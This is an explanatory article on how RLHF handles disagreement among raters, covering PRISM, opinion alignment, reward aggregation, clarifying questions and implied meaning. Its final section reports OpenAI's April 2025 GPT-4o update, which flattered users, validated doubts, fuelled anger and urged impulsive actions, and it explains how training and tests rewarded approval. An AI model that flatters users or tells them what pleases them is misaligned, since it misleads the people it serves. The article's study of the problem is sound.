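Most preference datasets record which answer a rater preferred but almost nothing about the rater, so researchers can't use them to find out whether different kinds of people want different answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that links every rating to the rater's profile.

The PRISM researchers recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. The UK and US samples roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Participants first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a language model should behave. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations with models: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial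 in their community or country.

Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message. Participants rated every reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, the participants received no guidelines about what makes an answer good. The researchers told the models to limit replies to 50 words so that length would influence the ratings less.

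### Different raters, different winners

In the survey, participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether it should share their values, where the average rating was 54 and the standard deviation was 26.

People from different backgrounds also raised somewhat different topics. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. But the topics overlapped a lot. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked almost exactly the same question, whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when their questions matched, so the choice of topic doesn't fully explain the differences.

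The researchers then ranked the models by how often each one's replies beat the others'. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places in Africa. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations on controversial subjects but not in those with no set topic, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of the regional shifts may be due to chance, since rankings based on random samples of 100 participants varied considerably.

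In another experiment, Kirk and colleagues simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the US sample, found each group's favourite model, and measured how well it suited other participants. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited people badly. All-male groups tended to choose worse models for everyone else than mixed groups did. Groups of 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of the same size did, but worse ones for participants who weren't white.

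No model suited most people best. If US participants saw the most popular model's reply beside replies from three other models chosen at random, they would pick it 45% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, so people's tastes did overlap.

The participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated. A broader sample might disagree more. The researchers also compared existing models instead of training new ones, so the experiments don't measure how much a model would change if different people supplied its training data.

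### Whose opinions models express

An earlier study compared models' opinions with those of the public. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of US adults by Pew Research. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using this score:

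alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options, and W is the average distance the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale of options to match the group's answers. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group picks the first, "A great deal". A model that always picks the second option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always picks the fourth is three steps away and scores 0.

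The table compares OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The model with RLHF matched all four groups less well, but the drop was smaller for liberals and for people with high incomes. One reason for the general drop is that text-davinci-003 usually assigned more than 99% of the probability to a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden, while real groups are divided. Santurkar and colleagues describe its answers as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

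They also point out that the groups it matched best resemble the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT, although OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models. The two models in the table have different base models, which was also a problem in Hofmann's comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, expressed much the same opinions as base models. The study therefore shows that some tuned models had narrow opinions, but not how much of that narrowness RLHF caused.

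*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison because it tested the same model, OLMo 2 7B, at successive stages of training. Post-training brought the model's answers closer to those in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. It moved them further from those in Santurkar's US data and a third survey, at least before a statistical correction. Whether post-training makes a model more representative therefore depends partly on which population researchers compare it with.

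Post-trained models may contain more information about disagreement than their own answers suggest. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that these models were generally better than base models at estimating how a group's answers would divide among the options, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did best.

Current models are less reliable when they have to answer as members of particular groups. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) asked models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to answer four questions from the World Values Survey as people of a given country, age, education and so on. The median score for matching each group's answers was 0.83 out of 1. But the median score for getting the differences between groups right was 0.06, where 0 means that the pairs of groups that differed most in the survey were no more likely than other pairs to differ most in the model's answers.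 A model can therefore look accurate on average but be wrong about which groups disagree most. The study didn't test whether preference tuning causes this.

### One score for everyone

Disagreement is a problem for RLHF because the reward model gives each answer one score, whoever is reading it. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that if raters who want different things compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard training method ranks the answers by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

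Suppose 60 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to each of the other answers, but B has a higher average than A because every rater prefers B to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula puts B's score about 0.31 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, although 60% actually choose A. If the developers remove C, which no rater ranks first, from the data, A gets the higher score.

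B may still be a reasonable choice, since no rater ranks it last and 40 rank A last. But the outcome depends on which answers the raters see. In practice, a model writes the answers, so some kinds appear far more often than others. If C rarely appeared, A would win.

Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If 21 of the 60 raters who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 59.5%, just below A's 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives raters an incentive to lie.

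The average win rate also ignores how much an answer matters to each person. The researchers imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose hearing about the grants is worth −1 to the 80% of users who don't need them and 10 to the 20% who do. The average benefit of mentioning them is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so the chatbot should mention them, even though four comparisons in five favour leaving them out.

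Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. The usual method does rank answers by average benefit under certain conditions, such as when differences between raters act like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. A method that gave more weight to strong preferences would risk letting a few people with extreme views decide the outcome.

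### How training sharpens a split

Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-uniformity in a model's answers. In RLHF, the model tries to raise its score without paying too large a KL penalty. It reaches the best balance when moving a little probability from one answer to another would no longer help. At that point, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same for every answer y, which gives:

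π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely at the start, and 60% of raters prefer A. Their scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1, A becomes 1.5 times as likely as B, which reproduces the 60/40 split. If β is 0.1, A becomes 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely, so the model gives A about 98% of the time. If β is 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT, the optimal model would give B only about once in 640 million answers. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

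In the three-answer example, the effect would also make the model give B about 21 times as often as A, even though most raters prefer A, if all three answers were equally likely at the start and β was 0.1.

Experiments have found a similar loss of variety. *Position* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Robert Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF often made a model's output less diverse. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that people's survey answers vary more than models' do, a particular problem for instruction-tuned models. These studies measured variety after training, so they can't show that it was lost exactly as the formula predicts.

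Less variety in a model's answers isn't always bad. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that assigns a 90% probability to the answer being yes. It should reply "probably" every time instead of "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. But on a political question, less variety can hide a view that many people hold.

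A larger β would preserve more variety, but developers usually set one β for the whole training run. A 60/40 split among raters produces the same difference in scores whether the 40% hold different values or made an arithmetic mistake. Training therefore can't preserve the first kind of split and remove the second without information besides the score to distinguish them.

### Rewards that allow for disagreement

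One option is to train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's 2022 data without giving the reward model labels that separated comparisons about helpfulness from those about harmlessness.

The researchers measured what share of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves rather than from information missing from the data. For one version of the method, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the two were combined. The method had therefore detected a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without anyone labelling it.

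The researchers also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. Another version of the new method initially did so in 32.1% of cases, but this fell to 13.4% when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

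This result is promising and the loss in accuracy is small, but the researchers didn't use these reward models to train a chatbot. Scoring near the bottom of the range could also discourage useful answers, such as a frank answer to a political question, simply because people disagree about them.

Other methods represent groups of people separately. Sahoo and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF, which models several groups of users and trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022, in which a system predicts how each rater would judge an online comment and the developer chooses which kinds of people make up the "jury" and in what proportions. When they gave more weight to minority groups' judgements of toxic comments, the system's measured performance fell. They took this as evidence that no classifier can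 satisfy every user.

Developers can also try to adapt a model to a particular group or country, but simple methods have had limited success. In Santurkar's study, telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but the gaps between groups remained. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that adding demographic information to the prompt couldn't reliably correct social biases in reward models. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), asking a question in the language of the original survey worked better than existing methods, although people who share a language may still disagree.

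Further training doesn't necessarily help models represent disagreement within a population. Da Silva and colleagues trained open models on typical Mexican survey answers. The models' average answers moved closer to those of Mexican respondents, improving by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the overall score for representing different groups within Mexico fell by 0.010.

Personalised rewards would allow the same response to receive different scores for different people. PRISM could help developers train these rewards because it contains both ratings and profiles of the raters. But such profiles create privacy risks, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that adapting models to users' opinions could increase polarisation and create echo chambers. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

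### Can better RLHF solve this?

Casper and colleagues divide the problems with RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They consider choosing more representative raters and reducing the loss of variety tractable. But they consider a single reward function's inability to represent a diverse society a fundamental limitation. The usual method treats disagreements between raters as noise.

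The distinction shows why hiring more varied raters wouldn't be enough. If developers combine their judgements in the usual way, the majority's preferences will still tend to prevail. However, whether the problem is fundamental depends partly on what counts as RLHF. Methods that predict a range of scores or model several groups still learn from human feedback, but they drop the assumption that everyone shares one reward. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp and that such methods can reduce the problem.

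Sahoo and colleagues argue for a stricter limit, which they call the alignment trilemma. They claim that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values, remain computationally feasible to train, and withstand attacks or changes in how people use it. According to their formula, the computation needed to represent everyone robustly grows in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context of a request. With 50 dimensions, 2^d is about a quadrillion.

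The argument is less conclusive than it sounds. The paper claims a proof but doesn't write one out. It acknowledges that it has no experimental evidence and that its worst-case reasoning may overstate the cost. Its definition of representativeness is also weak. A system qualifies if the reward model correctly estimates how much people value its behaviour on average. If 90% of people valued the behaviour at 1 and 10% at 0, an estimate of 0.9 would count as perfect, even though the behaviour had no value to one person in ten.

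The paper also puts the usual amount of training data at 1,000 to 10,000 human comparisons, but Anthropic collected about 160,000 for its 2022 assistant. Sahoo and colleagues are probably right to suggest that there are trade-offs between diversity, cost and robustness, but they haven't established how severe these are.

### What are raters for?

Developers need to decide why they are asking raters before they decide how to handle disagreement. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the philosopher Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Evidence can be about facts or about what a community thinks, so the table lists the two separately.

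| Role | Whom to choose | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | Treat it as noise |
| Provide evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | A majority verdict may be enough |
| Provide evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Preserve the proportions |
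| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Use a fair way of deciding, such as majority rule |

Coyne places InstructGPT mainly in the first category because OpenAI favoured raters who agreed with its researchers. He sees Anthropic's 2022 raters, who applied their own standards, mainly as a source of evidence.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of asking raters. For example, if a company wants to learn what a community finds offensive, it shouldn't remove raters who disagree with its staff. Vague instructions can cause similar trouble. If a company tells raters only to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may apply what they think is company policy, while others use their own standards. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why raters often disagree.

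A company could also claim that its raters represent the public while continuing to overrule them, which would make it look less responsible for the results than it is. A representative sample therefore doesn't give raters authority unless the developer also agrees to accept their decisions, even when it would have chosen differently.

Coyne recommends collecting and processing ratings separately for different kinds of question. Developers could decide a chatbot's tone themselves, ask people with relevant knowledge to check medical facts, consult a community about what it finds offensive, and let a representative group decide whether the chatbot should take sides in political controversies. This would require more computing power than a single process. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each set of ratings when they conflict. Coyne leaves open whether designers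 should make that decision themselves, base it on evidence or leave it to the public.

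## Ambiguous requests: why models answer when they could ask

People can also judge an answer differently because they read the request differently. Somebody who asks when the football season starts may mean soccer or American football. A person who wasn't sure would ask which, but chatbots usually pick one meaning and answer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi suggest that RLHF encourages this, because raters compare replies without seeing how the conversation would have continued after a clarifying question.

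### Why a question loses the comparison

Suppose 100 people ask when the football season starts, and half mean soccer while the other half mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies 50 people immediately. Asking which sport they mean satisfies nobody at first, but it might satisfy 95 people one turn later, allowing for a few who give up or whom the model misunderstands.

If the same 100 people compare the two replies before the conversation continues, the 50 who meant soccer prefer the answer, because it already gives them what they wanted. If the other 50 all prefer the question, the result is a tie. But if ten of them choose the answer, perhaps because it looks more complete, it wins by 60 to 40. Reinforcement learning can then widen the gap, as with any 60/40 split among raters. With a β of 0.1, a model that used to ask half the time could end up asking about 2% of the time.

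Raters have even less reason than these users to prefer a clarifying question. They usually judge strangers' prompts, so a wrong guess doesn't affect them. Showing them more of the earlier conversation doesn't help much, because the benefit of a question comes after the reply they are judging. Kaplan's team gave their reward models the whole conversation so far, but the models still scored only the latest reply.

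### Judging a reply by what follows

Zhang and colleagues propose that the rater answer the model's question, see its next reply, and only then compare that reply with the direct answer. In the football example, asking is now preferred, because it satisfies 95 people and guessing satisfies 50. If both do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

The researchers tested this with simulated users. They took real Google searches that annotators had labelled with the different answers people might expect, and simulated one user for each answer. Three small base models first learned to write clarifying questions by imitating examples from GPT-4. Each model then wrote six questions for every search. The simulated users replied to each question, and another model used each reply to produce an answer. The researchers ranked the questions by how many users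 received the answer they expected, then trained the models on these rankings with direct preference optimisation.

For comparison, they also trained the models on rankings from Starling, a public reward model trained on 3.8 million ordinary, one-turn comparisons. The table gives the results on 1,960 test questions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of expected answers it found.

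| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained by imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then one-turn judgements | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then judgements of the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, trained on judgements of the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Judging clarifying questions by the answers they led to raised the score by 4.4 to 5.6 points compared with judging a single turn. Single-turn judgements did little better than imitation, except with Llama 2.

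However, the gain over one-turn judgements was larger on questions with only one expected answer (7.3 points with Llama 2, for example) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 points). Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users had already been told the answer. Although the researchers discarded any reply that contained it, the remaining replies could still have hinted at it. Real users can't give such hints if they don't know the answer, so the experiment may overstate how much they would benefit.

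The experiment also doesn't test whether RLHF makes models ask less. Starling ranked questions only against other questions, so the comparison shows only that one-turn judgements are worse at picking a useful question. The researchers "speculate" that such judgements explain why chatbots rarely ask.

### Does preference tuning stop models asking?

More direct evidence comes from research on grounding acts, the things people say to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three of them: asking what somebody meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what somebody said. They took 300 conversations between people about emotional support, language teaching and charitable donations, and had GPT-3.5 write its own reply at each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader. On average, its replies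 were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on example conversations, then applied direct preference optimisation. They measured how often the model used each act and how well its timing matched the human supporters' timing. In the table, the agreement score in brackets is 0 for chance and 100 for a perfect match. The score for people compares human supporters with each other.

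| Act in emotional support conversations | People | Mistral, supervised fine-tuning only | Mistral after preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% (36) | 20.0% (18) | 16.0% (15) |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% (30) | 12.1% (27) | 19.1% (19) |
| Request for clarification | 3.1% (48) | 0.5% (12) | 0.9% (10) |

As preference tuning went on, the model's use of all three acts matched people's less closely. It asked fewer follow-up questions but acknowledged people more often. It had almost never asked for clarification even before preference tuning, so that stage can't be the main reason this model seldom did.

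Mistral's preference data came from AI feedback, but the researchers also tested Llama 7B models tuned on human comparisons, including Anthropic's. Proximal policy optimisation reduced the frequency of grounding acts by 7% on average and agreement with people on when to use them by 39%. Direct preference optimisation reduced them by 12% and 42.5%. These results suggest that preference tuning only slightly reduces the number of grounding acts and mainly makes models worse at choosing when to use them.

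The comparisons themselves may discourage questions. In the data used for Mistral, 13.8% of preferred answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question, so it doesn't show how the AI judge treated clarifying questions.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues analysed real users' conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. They corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages, compared with 3% when people talked to a human playing the assistant. In the ChatGPT logs, users corrected, reworded or restarted a request 12% of the time at the start of a conversation, but 30% of the time after a message that had already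 done so.

The human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns, so a low rate isn't a fault in itself. Their tasks differed from those in the chat logs, which may explain why they rarely needed to ask. The clearer difference was that chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

Models may fail to ask even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When answering the same questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so only about 5% of the time. Giving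 the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, so they were worse at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones than the 60% to 80% range implies. The researchers had told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers for seeming helpful, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

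The habit may also begin before preference tuning. Shaikh and colleagues cite 2024 research that found models tend to follow instructions even without training to do so, probably because web text contains many instructions followed by results. Preference tuning would then strengthen an existing tendency to answer.

### Requests revealed in stages

If a model answers without asking a question, the user can still add the missing details later, but the model then has to revise its first answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model that answers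 before it learns about the melting will calculate three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

GPT-4o-mini played the user in over 200,000 conversations with 15 models, covering programming, databases, arithmetic and writing. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. Dividing the instructions had also changed their wording, so the researchers gave the models all the pieces together as a list. The models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

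The models kept most of their ability to do the tasks. Their performance in the best conversations fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad conversations about the same task more than doubled. In the bad ones, the models tended to answer too soon, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which left more room for assumptions. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 65.3%, still far below its 93.0% with complete instructions.

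Laban and colleagues tested finished chatbots and didn't compare models before and after preference tuning, so their results can't show whether RLHF caused the fault. The simulated users also never warned the models that more details were coming.

Training can remove much of the fault, whatever its cause. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B got 44.7% of staged requests right before it was trained to hold back until it had enough information, and 71.7% afterwards. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples of holding back used in that training. When Llama wrote the examples itself, it reached 70.1%, so it could evidently hold back already but didn't do so by default.

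Newer tests still find that models do worse as a conversation goes on, but the results are harder to interpret. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested models on an opening request and two follow-ups that depended on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-5.4-mini lost only 2.1 points, but it had started much lower, at 57.6%. The AI judge didn't see what the models had looked up for earlier requests, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused this information. The paper warns that the conversation itself may not have caused the decline.

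*SCB* (2026) tested four commercial voice systems, which scored 5 to 25 points lower when they received a request in stages than when they heard the same pieces together. GPT-4o Realtime still did better in stages (76.6%) than with the original wording of the request (70.0%). All four belong to the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generations, so the test provides little evidence about the latest models.

### The cost of asking too often

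Asking isn't always better than guessing, because every question takes up the user's time. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, c the cost to the user of answering a question, and w the cost of receiving a wrong answer and correcting it. If a question always clears up the meaning, asking is worthwhile when:

c < (1 − p) · w

In the football example, p is 0.5, so the model should ask if a wrong answer is more than twice as bad for the user as being asked a question. If nine users in ten meant soccer, a wrong answer would have to be more than ten times as bad. A wrong guess about a football season does very little harm, since the user can just name the other sport, but a wrong guess about which medicine somebody has taken could do far more.

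Zhang's method doesn't include c, apart from its rule about ties. If 90 of the 100 users meant soccer, a question that eventually satisfied 95 would still score higher than an answer that satisfied 90 at once. All 100 users would have to answer the question so that five more got the right information.

The version that could choose between asking and answering had trouble identifying when a clarifying question was necessary. With Llama 2, it asked in 56% of cases. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% expected from asking at random at the same rate. It was better at identifying when its direct answer would be correct, which may matter more to users.

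Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask at the wrong times. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to use grounding acts in emotional support conversations, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its messages, up from 11% and well above the 28% for people. Its requests for clarification rose from none to about 1%, but their timing matched that of people's requests slightly less well than chance. They also warn that frequent questions can lead users to reveal private information.

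A better approach is to predict which requests need a question. Shaikh and colleagues later built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 real prompts, some clear and some that needed a question. Ordinary chatbots handled 96% of the clear prompts correctly but only about 2% of the others, because they almost never asked anything. The researchers then trained a model to predict from a prompt whether the user would run into trouble, and told Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question only when that model predicted trouble. Llama scored 54% overall, compared with an average of 23% for ordinary chatbots.

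This comparison favours the new method because the researchers used the same kind of predictor to select the test prompts. Some of the prompts also don't clearly need a clarifying question. For "What causes tailbone pain?", a list of common causes might be more useful than first asking about the user's symptoms.

A model can sometimes avoid both guessing and asking by answering every likely meaning in one reply. For the football season, it could give both dates in a sentence. Users get their answer whichever meaning they intended, and a rater can see the reply's value without continuing the conversation. This works less well when a request has many possible meanings or needs a long answer, such as a cover letter.

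### Implied meaning

A request can also have a clear meaning that its words don't state. A person who asks "Have you seen my phone?" usually wants to know where it is. An early instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002, replied "Yes, I have seen your phone." *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a test of indirect replies. In one item, Esther asks Juan to a party and he replies "I have to work", which means no. A model passes if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".

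On 600 such exchanges, people were right 86.2% of the time. Without examples in the prompt, base models scored between 51% and 61% (guessing would give 50%), early OpenAI models trained on varied instructions scored 71% to 72%, and GPT-4 scored 82%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when the researchers gave it five worked examples with the reasoning written out. For instance, when someone asked whether there was a bus to the station and was told "You can't rely on it", GPT-4 recognised that this meant yes only when it reasoned first.

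Two versions of the same Cohere model, which differ only in instruction tuning, provide the best test of the claim that training chatbots makes them take people too literally. With five examples in the prompt, the base version scored 65.1% and the tuned one 75.4%, which is evidence against the claim. Without examples, the scores were 58.5% and 60.2%, and Ruis and colleagues think the tuned model had misunderstood the format of the task rather than the replies.

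The kind of tuning mattered too. T0 and Flan-T5, which had learned from standard language tasks with one instruction per task, did no better than base models. The successful models had learned from data in which each example had its own instruction. Developers can do this tuning with or without human comparisons, so the result supports instruction tuning in general but doesn't show what RLHF added. The test also covers only replies that mean yes or no, and a reply can imply more than that. Someone who asks to borrow a stapler and hears "Here's the key to my office" has to infer that the answer is yes, that the stapler is in the office, and that the office is locked.

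Tuning for instructions and chat may help large models less than small ones. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 14 tasks involving implied meaning and other uses of context. Tuning helped smaller models considerably, but larger base models did about as well as their chat versions.

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) compares base models with versions after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation, and classifies the reasons one version's interpretation beat another's. After preference tuning, a larger share of wins depended on recognising politeness, social roles and what suits the situation. This suggests that preference tuning can improve social understanding, although that share doesn't measure how accurate the models became. *Understand the Implication* (2025) proposes training for implied meaning directly, using preference optimisation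 to teach models to reason about indirect answers.

Tests of politeness often don't measure whether a model understands a polite hint. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), for example, compares how rude and polite prompts affect the performance of Llama 2 70B and its base model.

The evidence on sarcasm is even weaker. In *SarcasmBench* (2024), RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained to detect sarcasm, had an average F1 score of 71.3 on three datasets. Mistral 7B scored 57.0 and Llama 3 8B scored 23.0, even with examples in the prompt. These models differ in far more than their preference tuning. No controlled test appears to have compared how well one model understands sarcasm before and after RLHF, or indirect requests such as the one about the phone.

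## ChatGPT's tone: the flattering GPT-4o update and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI has described two cases where training gave ChatGPT a tone the company hadn't intended. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter users. Later that year, OpenAI noticed that its models were mentioning goblins more and more often, and eventually traced the habit to a playful personality called Nerdy. These were product faults rather than experiments, so most of the evidence about their causes comes from OpenAI's own investigations.

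### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night they changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

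The update combined several changes meant to help ChatGPT make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effects of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

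An invented example shows how adding a useful signal can make a model worse. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The model could give a candid answer or a flattering one, and training adds up two scores for each answer.

| Answer | Main signal | User approval | Total at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

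The candid answer scores higher overall as long as user approval has less than 37.5% of the weight. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, even though both answers and their four individual scores are unchanged.

Reinforcement learning then enlarges the difference. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the strength of the KL penalty, β, is 0.1. The optimal model would flatter the user about 20% of the time with the original weights and 73% of the time with equal weights.

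### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages it and the company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

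The staff who talk with each new model before launch, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", came closest to noticing the fault. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but they didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

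The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers and how much people used the product, and the new reward signal was also based on such clicks. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. The testers judged the model by a different standard, the behaviour OpenAI had set out in its Model Spec. Their success in one case doesn't show that impressions are generally more reliable than measurements, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

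### Do raters reward agreement?

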